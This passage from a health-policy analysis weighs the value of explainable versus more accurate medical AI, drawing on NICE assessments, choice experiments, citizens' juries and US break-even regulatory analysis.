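Both views are partly right. An explanation's instrumental value belongs under benefit and harm, and a separate question could lead assessors to count it twice. Its non-instrumental value would not be counted there, but an assessor might raise it under autonomy or respect for persons. The separate question is mainly useful as a reminder and doesn't help much with the decision itself. An assessor could answer "to a limited extent" for the opaque screening model and "fully" for the interpretable one, and the committee would know no more about whether the difference is worth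 40 QALYs.

The proposal also rests on thin evidence, as Refolo and colleagues acknowledge. They drew on only six articles and six specialists, nearly all of them European. Veskoukis and colleagues tested a similar list more formally by asking 18 Greek experts to rate 32 ethical statements for use in assessing precision medicine, which matches treatments to patients' genetic and other characteristics. A statement needed at least 13 experts to call it necessary, and 15 statements passed. These included some from the group on digital health and AI, which covered explainability, human oversight and biased algorithms. The experts dropped every statement on environmental sustainability, a topic Refolo and colleagues want to add.

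In a second round, at least 17 of the 18 experts endorsed each remaining statement. Agreement is easier when experts don't have to choose between statements. Veskoukis and colleagues did not rank the statements, so a committee using their checklist would still have to decide which should take priority when two conflict.

### NICE's assessments of AI products

NICE has assessed several AI products. In two assessments from 2025, its committees recommended opaque software without discussing whether anyone could understand how it reached a particular result. Explicability changed none of their recommendations.

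NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025) covers five products for urgent care, where the staff who first read an X-ray are often not radiologists. NICE allowed hospitals to use four of them for two years while the companies collect more evidence. It restricted the fifth to research because it found no study comparing staff with and without the product. In one of the main studies, emergency doctors found 61% of fractures without the software and 74% with it.

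The committee was willing to depart from the economic model's results. The model gave one product, Rayvolve, a negative net health benefit because a study had found that it raised more false alarms than unaided staff. The manufacturer said the study had used an outdated version. After looking at another study with better results, the committee decided that Rayvolve could still be good value. It also thought the model understated the harm of a missed fracture, because pain was the only consequence the model included. The committee recorded its reasons for each of these judgements about evidence.

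The committee dealt with patients' concerns more briefly. Patient experts said that some people might distrust the software because they saw it as replacing human contact. The committee responded that staff should tell patients about the software and explain what it does and what staff do. Some experts worried that staff would rely on the software too much, and the committee suggested that staff read each X-ray before looking at the AI's result. It also wanted hospitals to have clear rules for cases where staff and the AI disagree. An explanation of the AI's result might help in those cases, but none of the eight kinds of further evidence NICE asked for concerns explanations.

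The second assessment is a harder test of the committee's approach, because the software, DERM, can act without a clinician. It analyses photographs of skin lesions from people whose GPs have referred them urgently for suspected cancer, and can discharge them from the urgent pathway if it classifies the lesion as benign. In NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), the committee allowed this for three years while the company gathers evidence. It required a clinician's review only for people with black or brown skin, because there was little data on DERM's accuracy for them. For others, a clinician reviews the case when necessary.

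Some patients had said that a clinician's review was important to their accepting the AI. The committee's lay members preferred face-to-face assessment and feared that people discharged by software alone might not trust the result and would return to their GP. The committee recorded these views, but it required review in one group for reasons of accuracy. For everyone else, it relied on informed consent and on telling people about waiting times and how DERM's performance compares with dermatologists'. These disclosures don't include the reason for a person's own result.

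Explaining DERM's decisions to clinicians might have had a measurable benefit. At two NHS trusts, clinicians who checked those decisions overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges DERM proposed. About 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be cancer, so 1,000 referrals would include about 60 cancers. With the accuracy measured at those trusts, DERM would propose discharging nearly 700 people, of whom no more than two or three would have cancer. Clinicians would send roughly 300 of the 700 back to the urgent pathway, almost all unnecessarily. If explanations allowed clinicians to halve that number safely, about 150 people per 1,000 would avoid an unnecessary urgent assessment. They might also persuade clinicians to accept the two or three wrong discharges, so the effect of explanations would need testing. NICE did not include such a test in the evidence it requested.

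The procedure around the DERM decision met the conditions of accountability for reasonableness fairly well. NICE published its answers to comments on the draft in an 88-page document. Some organisations then claimed that the committee had breached NICE's process, and a separate panel examined whether the committee had properly considered patients' views and the risks. In March 2026 NICE updated its account of the evidence it needs but did not change its recommendations. The procedure did not put explicability on the agenda, because even a fair process can consider only the matters that someone raises.

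More recent work suggests the same priorities. In May 2026 NICE issued its *Final scope for the evaluation of Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies*, which covers tools that help pathologists diagnose breast cancer. The research plan on NICE's website has six questions, covering patient outcomes, accuracy, the running of pathology services, existing research on costs, value for money and gaps in the evidence. The researchers will look at patients' and clinicians' experiences as part of the question about services, so explanations could come up there, but none of the six questions is specifically about explanations.

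NICE's general guidance on AI doesn't fill the gap. *Guidance and plans for AI at NICE*, a presentation by NICE associate director Sonabend-Friend (2026), lists a position statement and a statement of intent as the current documents. Position statements are NICE's preliminary guidance on methods that are still developing. This one concerns researchers who use AI to produce evidence for NICE, for example by searching the literature, and gives committees no method for weighing an opaque product against an interpretable one. According to Medtech Insight's *Companies Must Establish A ‘Realistic Value Proposition’ For AI Products, NICE Says*, Clíodhna Ní Ghuidhir, NICE's principal scientific adviser for AI, said assessors want "robust evidence, comparing AI to ground truth" from companies.

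Neither NICE committee had to choose between a more accurate model and a more intelligible one. The products they assessed read images, a task for which there is rarely an interpretable competitor, so the alternative was staff working without AI or with less of it. Their decisions therefore do not show how much, if at all, the committees value explanations.

NICE may also be leaving the matter to the medical device regulator, the MHRA. At an MHRA workshop on explainability, participants agreed that developers and other groups need different kinds of explanation. But a regulator decides whether each product is acceptable, and it could approve both screening models. For a national programme, the UK National Screening Committee would then choose between them.

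### The two screening models

If a NICE committee did have to choose, its rules would favour the opaque model. The two cost the same and the opaque one gains more QALYs, so in economists' terms it dominates. NICE tells HealthTech committees to normally recommend an option when strong evidence shows that it dominates the alternatives. If they can't distinguish two products by cost-effectiveness, they can tell hospitals what else to consider, including features that matter to patients or staff. In practice, explicability would be a tie-breaker.

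Two models may appear equally accurate only because the studies were small. If researchers test each model on different people, they need about 900 people with the disease per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that one model finds 80% of cases and the other 85%. With one case per 100 people, that means screening 90,000 people with each model. Few products reach NICE with that much evidence. In one of the DERM studies, the software found 94% of cancers and dermatologists working from photographs found 97%, so the software would miss 30 more of every thousand cancers. The margins of error overlapped, and in another study DERM did slightly better than face-to-face review, so the committee saw no evidence that it was less sensitive.

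With similar data on the two screening models, a committee could reasonably declare a tie and prefer the interpretable one because patients can follow it. But if the true gap were 50 people a year, the programme would lose 40 QALYs annually even though nobody had decided that explanations were worth that much. A committee that uses explicability to break a tie should therefore publish its best estimate of the gap, however uncertain, and say whether it would make the same choice if that estimate were correct.

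## What people say they would trade for an explanation

A committee that publishes how many QALYs it gave up for an interpretable model still has to guess whether the people it screens would have made the same choice. Researchers can ask them, but asking only whether they want explanations helps little, because explanations sound attractive when people can have them without giving anything up. Economists prefer to have people choose between options that each lack something, usually in a discrete choice experiment.

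### From choices to a trade-off

In a discrete choice experiment, each person chooses several times between invented options that differ in a few features. For *Physicians’ preferences and willingness to pay for artificial intelligence-based assistance tools* (2022), von Wedel and Hagist asked 114 German radiologists to choose ten times between two AI tools, with the option of taking neither. The tools differed in supplier, use, quality, time saved and price, which was €3, €6 or €9 per scan.

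Analysts assume that people pick the option with the highest utility, meaning the one they value most overall:

U = V + ε

V = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

Each x is a feature of the option, and each β is the weight people give to that feature. The ε stands for everything that affects the choice but that the analyst can't observe. For the two screening models, the formula could be:

V = β₁ × explanation + β₂ × detection + β₃ × cost

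Here "explanation" is 1 if people can follow the model's calculation and 0 if they can't, "detection" is the percentage of cases found, and "cost" is what each person pays in pounds. People dislike paying, so β₃ is negative. The most common statistical model, the conditional logit, says that the chance of someone choosing option A over option B is:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(V(B) − V(A)))

Software then finds the weights that best fit the choices people made. An explanation adds β₁ to an option's utility, and each lost point of detection takes away β₂. The two cancel out when the loss equals:

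detection people would give up = β₁ / β₂

Dividing by the weight on cost gives a price:

money people would pay = β₁ / (−β₃)

Suppose a survey produces weights of 0.4 for the explanation, 0.1 for each percentage point of detection and −0.02 for each pound of cost. People would then give up four points of detection for the explanation, or pay £20 for it. The interpretable model finds 80% of cases and the opaque one 85%, so choosing the interpretable model means giving up five points. The opaque model is therefore narrowly preferred, although the formula predicts that 47.5% of people would still choose the interpretable one.

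The opaque model's better detection is worth more than the explanation when both are valued on the same scale. People in the survey would pay £20 for an explanation and £5 for each point of detection, or £25 for all five points. The £20 is more than the £12 per person that the five points are worth at £30,000 per QALY, but that comparison takes the value of the explanation from a survey and the value of health from NICE's threshold. A hospital that uses the threshold should instead value the explanation by the four points of detection people would trade for it. Four points are 40 people and 32 QALYs, which the threshold values at £9.60 per person, less than the £12 for all five.

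### Explainability in 27 choice experiments

A systematic review of research up to March 2026 found 27 studies that used choice experiments on AI in healthcare. The reviewers identified 30 combinations of a disease and a use for AI, and recorded which feature mattered most in each. Effectiveness, which includes diagnostic accuracy, mattered most in 17. Four of those 17 come from a single Australian study that gave people the same choices in four scenarios.

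The reviewers ranked features by relative importance. To calculate this, an analyst takes the difference in utility between a feature's best and worst levels and divides it by the sum of these differences for all the features. The result depends on which levels the researchers chose. With the invented weights above, and leaving out cost, the importance of an explanation changes like this:

| Detection rates shown to people | Utility of the best rate over the worst | Relative importance of the explanation |
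|---|---|---|
| 80% to 85% | 0.5 | 44% |
| 80% to 90% | 1.0 | 29% |
| 60% to 100% | 4.0 | 9% |

People would give up four points of detection for the explanation in every row. The reviewers cite a real example of the problem, a Chinese study in which accuracy ranged from 60% to 100% but waiting time only from zero to 30 minutes. This kind of ranking is therefore weak evidence about any particular trade-off.

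According to the review's table, 11 of the 27 studies included explainability, which ranked first in one and last in another. The study that ranked it first, *Designing Artificial Intelligence-Powered Health Care Assistants to Reach Vulnerable Populations* (2025) by Zheng, Long and colleagues, asked 300 South African students about a health chatbot. The students cared most about being able to use any of South Africa's official languages, and the reviewers seem to have classed this as explainability. None of the eight features in the study concerned how the AI reached an answer.

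Effectiveness came first in eight of the remaining ten studies. Explainability outranked performance in the other two, a Danish survey and a Singaporean survey that copied its design.

The reviewers also classify explainability as "performance", along with effectiveness, safety and decision uncertainty. They report that performance came first in 18 of the 30 settings, which are the 17 where effectiveness came first plus the South African chatbot. They therefore put both sides of the trade-off between accuracy and explanation in one category, and count a preference for local languages as a preference for performance.

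Ten of the studies estimated what people would give up in money or waiting time. People would pay between $0.08 and $0.26 for each extra percentage point of accuracy. The top figure appears to come from *Preferences for Artificial Intelligence Clinicians Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Liu, Tsang and colleagues, 2021), a survey in China. At $0.26 a point, the five-point gap in the screening example would be worth $1.30, or about £1, compared with £12 at NICE's threshold. Analysts should not apply a Chinese price for an ordinary diagnosis to a British screening programme, but the size of the difference shows that an analyst who takes the value of accuracy from one source and the value of an explanation from another could reach almost any conclusion.

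The reviewers list only the highest and lowest price from each study, and none of these is for an explanation of how an AI reached its answer. *Women's Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women's Health* comes closest. It found that Chinese women would pay ¥9.57 more for answers that were very easy to understand than for ones that were hard to understand, and ¥9.92 more for a chatbot that was always right than for one that was right 60% of the time. But they would pay ¥5.92 to go from 60% to 70% accuracy and only ¥5.39 to go from 60% to 80%. The margins of error overlap, so the survey could hardly measure the value of ten points of accuracy, let alone five. The ¥9.57 is also for clear wording, which doesn't require an interpretable model.

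### The Danish survey

Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021), in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, ran the survey that supporters of explainable AI have most reason to cite. They used two focus groups in 2019 to identify six features that mattered to people. They invited 1,678 members of a Danish survey panel, chosen to represent the adult population, and 1,027 completed the survey. Each person made 12 choices, each among three AI systems that a hospital might use to diagnose or treat them, and could reject all three.

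| Feature | Relative importance | Levels and their utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 46.8% | Doctor responsible (1.900); AI system responsible (−1.900) |
| Explanation | 27.3% | As explainable as a doctor's decision (1.106); less explainable (−0.270); no explanation (−0.836) |
| Discrimination | 14.8% | Tested for bias (0.602); not tested (−0.602) |
| Performance | 6.6% | Significantly better than a doctor (0.267); somewhat better (0.052); equally good (−0.319) |
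| Type of decision | 3.0% | Diagnosis (0.123); treatment planning (−0.123) |
| Severity of disease | 1.5% | Less severe only (0.060); all diseases (−0.060) |

An explanation as good as a doctor's adds 1.94 to a system's utility compared with no explanation. Performing significantly better than doctors, rather than equally well, adds 0.59, less than a third as much. Most of these people would take the explanation if they had to choose between the two improvements.

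Nobody in Ploug and colleagues' survey could choose a system that was worse than a doctor, because the researchers assumed that hospitals wouldn't introduce one. They say that performance arguably got little weight because of the performance levels they chose. Von Wedel and Hagist similarly dropped "worse" quality from their list because radiologists in early tests avoided every tool that had it. Omitting an unacceptable level makes the other choices more informative, but it also removes the losses that people would find hardest to accept.

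The survey's scale is too coarse for the screening example. Both models find far more cases than doctors do under usual care, so both would probably be rated "significantly better", and the fifty extra people with undetected disease wouldn't affect the rating.

The results on responsibility are more useful. A system that gives no explanation but leaves a doctor responsible has a combined utility of 1.06 on these two features, compared with −0.79 for a system that explains itself as well as a doctor but is itself responsible. The hospital can name a responsible consultant, and test for bias, without giving up the opaque model. It can also add a post hoc explanation, but this might not satisfy people. Moving from no explanation to a limited one adds only 0.57, while moving from a limited one to one as good as a doctor's adds another 1.38. If people regard a post hoc explanation as limited,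 it therefore lacks about 70% of the value of an explanation as good as a doctor's.

Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, repeated the survey with 596 people in Singapore. Responsibility again came first, at 31.5%, followed by explainability at 27.7% and testing for discrimination at 15.9%. Performance received about 9%. Two of the Danish researchers also worked on this survey, and its performance levels again started at "as good as a doctor's". The results therefore show that the pattern holds in another country, but not that it would hold if the AI were less accurate than a doctor. Toh and colleagues suggest strict standards of explanation for high-risk uses and more flexibility for low-stakes screening tools.

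### Two citizens' juries

In a citizens' jury, a small group of people hear evidence on a policy question and discuss it before they vote. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two juries that met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 members and lasted five days. The organisers chose the jurors from 451 applicants to match the English population in age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and answers to a question about automation, and paid them £500 each. Before the juries began, 23 of the 36 jurors were not very or not at all comfortable with fully automated decisions, even if accuracy kept improving.

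Jurors heard expert witnesses, some neutral and some arguing for a position, and an independent panel checked the materials for bias. They then considered three systems in four settings. An expert system could explain its reasoning from start to finish but was less accurate than a human expert. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, matched the expert, and people could find out which factors mattered but not how. A deep learning system was more accurate than the expert and gave no explanation. The 36 jurors voted as follows:

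| Setting | Full explanation, below expert accuracy | Partial explanation, expert accuracy | No explanation, above expert accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 (86%) |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 (92%) |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 (25%) |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 (22%) |

In the two medical settings, jurors mainly considered consequences. An accurate stroke diagnosis saves lives, and a well-matched kidney is less likely to fail. One juror compared a kidney match to a lottery: "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". Jurors also noted that doctors don't usually explain to stroke patients how they reached a diagnosis. In recruitment and criminal justice, jurors wanted explanations because people could use them to do better next time, and because jurors expected the data to contain more bias.

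These reasons make the medical result less general than it looks. Someone a screening model refers for tests may not care much how it reached that result, like the juror's lottery winner. But someone it doesn't refer may want to know whether it used the correct family history. Her position is closer to that of a rejected job applicant, who needs the reasons to challenge the decision. The juries considered stroke diagnosis and kidney matching, where the patient gets treatment or an organ, but not a screening programme that tells most people they need nothing further.

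Van der Veer and colleagues point out another limitation in the choice of witnesses. Those in the medical settings included a kidney patient and a support worker from a stroke charity, who spoke for the people affected, while those in the other settings were mostly people who would use the systems, such as recruitment staff. Jurors might have cared more about accuracy in recruitment if they had heard from someone who had wrongly lost a job. The two juries also differed on recruitment, with the Manchester jurors splitting evenly between the three systems and 14 of the 18 in Coventry choosing the random forest.

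The votes show which systems jurors preferred, but not how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation, because the systems differed in both at once and the organisers set the accuracy levels to make the choices clear. Jurors who chose deep learning for stroke preferred its higher accuracy to a partial explanation, but they might have voted differently if it had found only five more cases in a hundred. Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that the law shouldn't entitle people to an explanation of every AI decision regardless of the setting. They also suggest showing people the results of a simple model alongside those of a complex one. A screening programme that did this could act on the complex model's result and use the simple model to explain it when the two agree.

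### When accuracy and interpretability compete

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people, mostly Americans. Their answers depended heavily on whether the question asked them to give something up for an explanation. In the first four studies, people rated how important it was for an AI to be explainable "even if it performs accurately". Across twenty uses, from parole reviews to organising photographs, representative samples from the United States and Britain gave average ratings of 3.70 and 3.68 out of 5. Ratings were higher when the stakes were high or when the AI was sharing out something scarce, such as vaccines.

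In the fifth study, 261 Americans rated the importance of an explanation for AI models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The ratings fell slightly as accuracy rose but stayed above 3.7. Taken alone, these ratings might suggest that people value explanations almost regardless of accuracy.

In the last two studies, people moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was the reverse. Both groups, of 112 and 1,344 people, favoured accuracy on average. Their preference for accuracy was stronger when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce, the same conditions in which people had rated explanations as most important.

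People leaned only modestly towards accuracy. The published figures imply that the average answer was about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so many people must have put the slider in the middle or on the side of explanation. In the larger study, the effects of stakes and scarcity were tiny. One end of the slider was also odd, because an AI that is "not at all accurate" is useless however well it explains itself. Nussberger and colleagues add that their definition of accuracy emphasised mistakes, which may have made people value accuracy more. Slider positions also have no units, so nobody can convert them into missed cases.

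Toh and colleagues contrast their results with Nussberger's, which they describe as American findings. The contrast seems more likely to come from the difference in method than from the difference in country. The Singaporeans and Danes chose between systems that were all at least as good as doctors, and Nussberger's participants also valued explanations highly until they had to give up accuracy to get them.

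Not every result fits this account. Toh and colleagues report that about 70% of patients in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, a survey of more than 13,800 people in 43 countries, preferred explainable AI even if it meant less accuracy. However, "less accuracy" could mean one missed case or a hundred, and respondents may have imagined a small loss. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites a similar result from surveys about skin conditions, in which patients gave explainability a relative importance of 26.6% and diagnostic accuracy 20.6%. Patients who had used AI before preferred explainability by a wider margin, 29.5% to 16.0%, which weakens the idea that people want explanations only because AI is unfamiliar. But these weights depend on which levels of explainability and accuracy the researchers showed patients.

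### Newer experiments

Recent studies separate the reasons people want explanations. *Position* (2026), which argues that AI should reason more as people do, told participants that all the systems were equally accurate. Even so, 86.6% could imagine situations in which they would prefer one that reasons like a human. For kidney allocation and self-driving cars, their top three choices were all easy to understand. Participants even ranked an AI that reasoned like a human but that nobody could modify above an easily understood, modifiable AI that reasoned like a machine.

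This suggests that people value an intelligible system for more than its accuracy, which supports using explicability to choose between models that perform equally well. But the woman in the screening example may value the scoring rule less than the survey answers imply, because although she can follow how it adds up her points, doctors don't think about patients that way. The participants also gave up nothing for their preference, so the result doesn't show how much they would trade for an intelligible system.

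*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu et al., 2026) tested disclosure by showing 340 American patients pairs of labels for a smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. Information about regulatory approval, high performance, a doctor's oversight and the benefit over usual care each made patients more likely to trust a device, by 14% to 19%. None of the eight items on the labels explained an individual result. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 3,000 Americans, likewise concentrated on data quality, performance, governance and clinicians' oversight. A hospital could supply everything on Zhu's labels for an opaque model. To find out what interpretability adds, researchers would have to show people an interpretable model and an opaque one with the same label.

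Experiments with real money can test what people say. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had people act as lenders who could see an AI's predictions of which borrowers would fail to repay. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override it. But when their own bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. This avoidance largely disappeared when the explanations left out demographic details. Participants seem to have avoided information that would make a profitable decision uncomfortable.

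Another of Chan's experiments, registered as *Value of AI Explanations* (2025), measured how much people would pay to see an explanation of a prediction about a loan. It distinguishes three reasons for paying: curiosity, a sense of control, and the chance to make a better prediction by combining the explanation with something the person already knows. Harvard D3, a research institute, describes a case in which the AI rates a loan as high risk, possibly because the borrower had a two-year gap in employment. Someone who knows the reason for the gap could use the explanation to correct the prediction. Participants undervalued explanations even when these improved their accuracy, because they didn't think through how the explanation would combine with what they knew.

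Chan's participants were making decisions about other people, so they resemble the doctor more than the patient. But a patient survey still needs to distinguish the three reasons. Curiosity and a sense of control are part of an explanation's non-instrumental value. The gain in accuracy isn't, so including it would risk double counting. If patients make the same mistake as Chan's participants, their answers will also understate that gain, so researchers should measure it in trials and leave it out of the survey.

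### How the question changes the answer

People who choose an explained AI model in a survey may believe that it makes fewer mistakes, whatever the question says about accuracy. Researchers can reduce this effect by stating how many cases each model finds when doctors use it, and by telling people that the explanation won't change that number. They can then ask a few people how they chose. If many still say they chose the explained model because it was safer, the estimate of β₁ is too high.

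The description of the loss also matters. All of these statements are true of the interpretable screening model:

- It finds 80% of cases instead of 85%.
- It misses 200 people with the disease out of 100,000 screened, instead of 150.
- It gives each person invited an extra 1 in 2,000 chance of having the disease and not finding out.

When one person in a hundred has a disease, a five-point fall in the detection rate lowers overall accuracy by only 0.05 points, or 50 extra wrong results per 100,000 people. A survey that asks people to give up "five points of accuracy" may therefore lead them to imagine 5,000 extra wrong results, a hundred times the real number.

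The choices are also hypothetical. None of the 27 studies in the 2026 review compared people's survey choices with what they did in real life. People have no experience of choosing between screening models, and they may not have a settled preference to report. When Zheng and colleagues showed their students the same pair of chatbots twice, 72% made the same choice both times. Choosing at random would have produced a match half the time. Random inconsistency averages out in a large sample, but people who like the idea of an explanation and would never read one bias the estimate in one direction.

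Average weights can also hide disagreement. If 40% of people would give up ten points of detection for an explanation and 60% would give up none, the average is four points, as in the invented survey, but the majority would be worse off if any detection were given up. The reviewers found that 20 of the 28 experiments in the 27 studies looked for such differences. A programme could respond by offering the interpretable model to those who ask for it, provided it tells them about the extra risk. Fewer of the fifty would then go undetected, and those who did would have accepted the risk themselves.

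### Which answer should set policy

Committees need to decide whether to give more weight to surveys or juries when they disagree. A survey can represent a whole country and, in principle, produce an exchange rate. NICE already relies on public surveys for the quality weights in the QALY. But people answer in minutes, on a subject many have never considered. Jurors had five days, could question experts, and considered effects on other people, such as wasted kidneys and doctors' time. Only 36 took part, however, and their views depended on the witnesses they heard.

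The juries are the better evidence so far on whether people favour accuracy or explanations in medicine. Unlike the Danes and Singaporeans, the jurors faced an explicit loss of accuracy, and more than six in seven chose accuracy in both medical settings. That margin is too large to be due to the small sample, and many of the jurors had begun with doubts about automation. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026), a survey about automated decisions on prison, mortgages, jobs and insurance, similarly found that between 60% and 74% chose the most accurate options despite a risk of people manipulating the system. The juries' preference for explanations in criminal justice therefore probably reflects the value they put on reasons there, not a lack of interest in accuracy.

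Neither method has yet shown how large a loss people would accept for an explanation, because nobody has asked them about a gap like the one between the two screening models. A national programme could commission a survey that states how many people each model misses and keeps the disclosure and the responsible consultant the same for both. The survey should show losses from zero to perhaps ten points, so that the answer can fall on either side of five. A jury could then examine the survey findings after hearing from someone whose disease a screening programme had missed and someone who had tried and failed to get the reasons for a result.

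If the survey's figure were six points and the jury, knowing this, still chose the opaque model, the committee would have good reason to follow the jury. The jurors would have considered the same trade-off with more information, and could give reasons for the committee to publish and others to challenge. But if their reasons rested on a mistake about the evidence, such as believing that the interpretable model also raises more false alarms, the survey's figure would be the better guide. Whether a majority's preferences should settle the matter at all is a separate moral question.

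## Break-even analysis of rules that protect dignity

A programme may have to choose between the two screening models before anyone measures what an explanation is worth to the people screened. American government agencies often face the same difficulty when they can estimate what a rule will cost but its main benefit has no price. In a break-even analysis, they calculate how much the benefit would have to be worth to cover the cost, then judge whether it is plausibly worth that much. Agencies have applied this method to rules that protect people's dignity.

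### American guidance on benefits without a price

Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton issued in 1993, allows federal agencies to adopt a rule only if they conclude that its benefits justify its costs. In 2011, President Obama's Executive Order 13563 told agencies to measure both as accurately as they could, and let them also consider values that they can't easily put into numbers. Its examples are human dignity, fairness, equity and the way a rule's gains and losses fall on different people. The order doesn't specify how much weight agencies may give these values.

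The detailed guidance is in Circular A-4, from the White House budget office. Under the 2003 version, agencies should price what they can and run a break-even analysis when an important effect has no price. The Biden administration replaced that version in November 2023. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023), the new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024, but to most final rules only from 1 January 2025. The Trump administration withdrew it that same month. Agencies have gone back to the 2003 text, according to Cordes's *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026).

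Agencies don't always follow either version. Robinson (2025), in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, points out that analyses of many major rules lack reasonably complete estimates of benefits and costs, and that some give no figure for benefits. Rules with unpriced benefits are therefore common, and dignity is only one reason.

### The calculation

Let C be the yearly cost of a rule, B the yearly value of the benefits that do have a price, and N the number of people or events the rule affects. Then:

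break-even value per person or event = (C − B) / N

If none of the benefits has a price, this is simply the cost divided by the number of people or events. Sometimes the agency has a value for each event but doesn't know how many events the rule will prevent. It can then turn the formula round:

events the rule must prevent = C / value of preventing one event

The analyst then judges, without help from the formula, whether the benefit is plausibly worth this much or the rule will plausibly prevent this many events.

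### Sexual abuse in prisons

In 2003 the US Congress passed the Prison Rape Elimination Act, which required the Attorney General to write national standards for preventing sexual abuse in custody. The final standards, issued in 2012, cover staffing, video monitoring, training, investigations and audits. The Department of Justice's *Prison Rape Elimination Act Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2012) estimated that full nationwide compliance would cost $468.5 million a year for 15 years. That annual cost was 0.6% of what American prisons, jails and similar institutions spent in 2008. The law doesn't force states to comply, so the Department expected actual spending to be lower.

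The Department valued the prevention of abuse in two ways. One used a 2001 survey that asked Americans whether they would vote for each household to pay a set amount to prevent one in ten crimes of a given type in their community. The answers implied about $310,000 per rape in 2011 dollars. The other estimated the compensation a victim would need by adding the cost of medical and mental health care to jury awards for pain and suffering. This gave $480,000 for an adult who suffered the most serious kind of abuse and $675,000 for a juvenile. Many victims suffered less serious abuse, so the average was about $248,000.

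The Department preferred the compensation method, which produced these results:

| Type of facility | Yearly cost of the standards | Victims in 2008 | Fewer victims a year needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisons | $64.9 million | 89,700 | 282 (0.3%) |
| Jails | $163.4 million | 109,200 | 686 (0.6%) |
| Juvenile facilities | $131.9 million | 10,600 | 266 (2.5%) |
| Police and court lockups | $95.5 million | Unknown | 385 |
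| Community confinement | $12.8 million | Unknown | 52 |
| Total | $468.5 million | 209,400 known | 1,671 |

For jails, the Department estimated the yearly harm to the 109,200 victims at about $26 billion. The standards cost 0.6% of that, so they would break even if they prevented 0.6% of the harm, or the abuse of 686 people. Across all facilities, the standards needed to prevent the abuse of 1,671 people a year to break even, less than 1% of known victims. With other estimates of the number of victims and the value of preventing abuse, the break-even number ranged from 1,667 to 2,329.

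The Department judged a reduction of this size "entirely plausible". One state agency objected that no data could show how effective the standards would be. The Department conceded this might be true, but said nobody had given evidence that even such a modest effect was unrealistic. Its conclusion therefore rests on a judgement, but one that doesn't have to be very precise. If preventing abuse were worth half as much as the Department thought, the standards would need to reduce the number of victims by about 1.6%. If it were worth a tenth as much, the figure would be 8%, and the Department would have needed real evidence.

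The threshold also depends on the analyst's choices. The Department of Justice's *Initial Regulatory Impact Analysis for Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2011) put the reduction in abuse needed to cover the running costs at 2.06% to 3.13%. The final figure was about 1%, partly because the Department had raised its values for preventing abuse and had begun to count benefits as well as costs in lockups and community facilities. Both thresholds were low enough to justify the standards, but a change of this size could reverse a closer decision.

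Dignity had little effect on the result. The Department's values for preventing abuse already included some loss of dignity, because it treated "pain, suffering, and loss of dignity" as part of the victim's lost quality of life. In the study it relied on most, suffering and lost quality of life made up $171,389 of the $201,865 cost of a rape to an adult. The Department also listed benefits it couldn't price, such as less fear among other prisoners, safer workplaces for staff and the protection of constitutional rights.

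One organisation asked the Department to double the survey value because the government has a special duty to people it locks up. The Department accepted that abuse in custody might cost society more for this reason, but it found no evidence for any particular increase and made none. The calculation therefore excluded the only purely non-outcome value that anyone proposed adding, and the standards passed without it.

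### Accessible toilets

One requirement in the 2010 disability access rules would have failed a cost-benefit test without its unpriced benefits. The Department of Justice issued two sets of rules together that year, including *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in State and Local Government Services* (2010). The rules require more clear space around the toilet in single-user toilet rooms, so that a person can transfer sideways from a wheelchair. Someone might then be able to use the toilet in a local coffee shop alone for the first time.

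The rules as a whole easily passed a cost-benefit test, with net benefits of $9.3 billion at a discount rate of 7%, according to the Department of Justice's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2010). But the extra space was expensive in the roughly 11 million rooms whose doors open outwards, because owners lost floor space they could have used for something else. The main benefit given a dollar value was the time users saved. A panel of experts estimated that some users would save about five and a half minutes per visit. The Department valued that time at just under $10 an hour, or roughly 90 cents per visit.

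That left a shortfall of $32.6 million a year. The Department of Justice expected people with the relevant disabilities to use these rooms about 677 million times a year, so the calculation was:

$32.6 million / 677 million uses = 4.8 cents per use

The requirement broke even if these people valued safety, independence and freedom from stigma and humiliation at just under five cents a visit, and hardly anyone would deny that they value them at least that much. The 677 million uses must include many in which a smaller room would have caused no difficulty. But even if the extra space mattered in only one visit out of a hundred, the break-even value would be $4.82 for each of those visits, and most people would probably still think it worth paying.

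The Department calculated that the benefits had to be worth more than five cents, but it never measured what they were worth. An agency that used five cents as the price of dignity in another rule could undervalue dignity enormously.

### Describing dignity precisely

Rachel Bayefsky's *Dignity as a value in agency cost-benefit analysis* (Yale Law Journal, 2014) argues that agencies should weigh dignity against costs without pricing it. One of her reasons is that dignity comes bundled with other benefits. The five-cent figure also covers safety and independence, so even a survey showing that people would pay 50 cents for the larger room wouldn't show how much of that was for dignity. Surveys about explanations have the same weakness when people pay partly because they think an explained model makes fewer mistakes.

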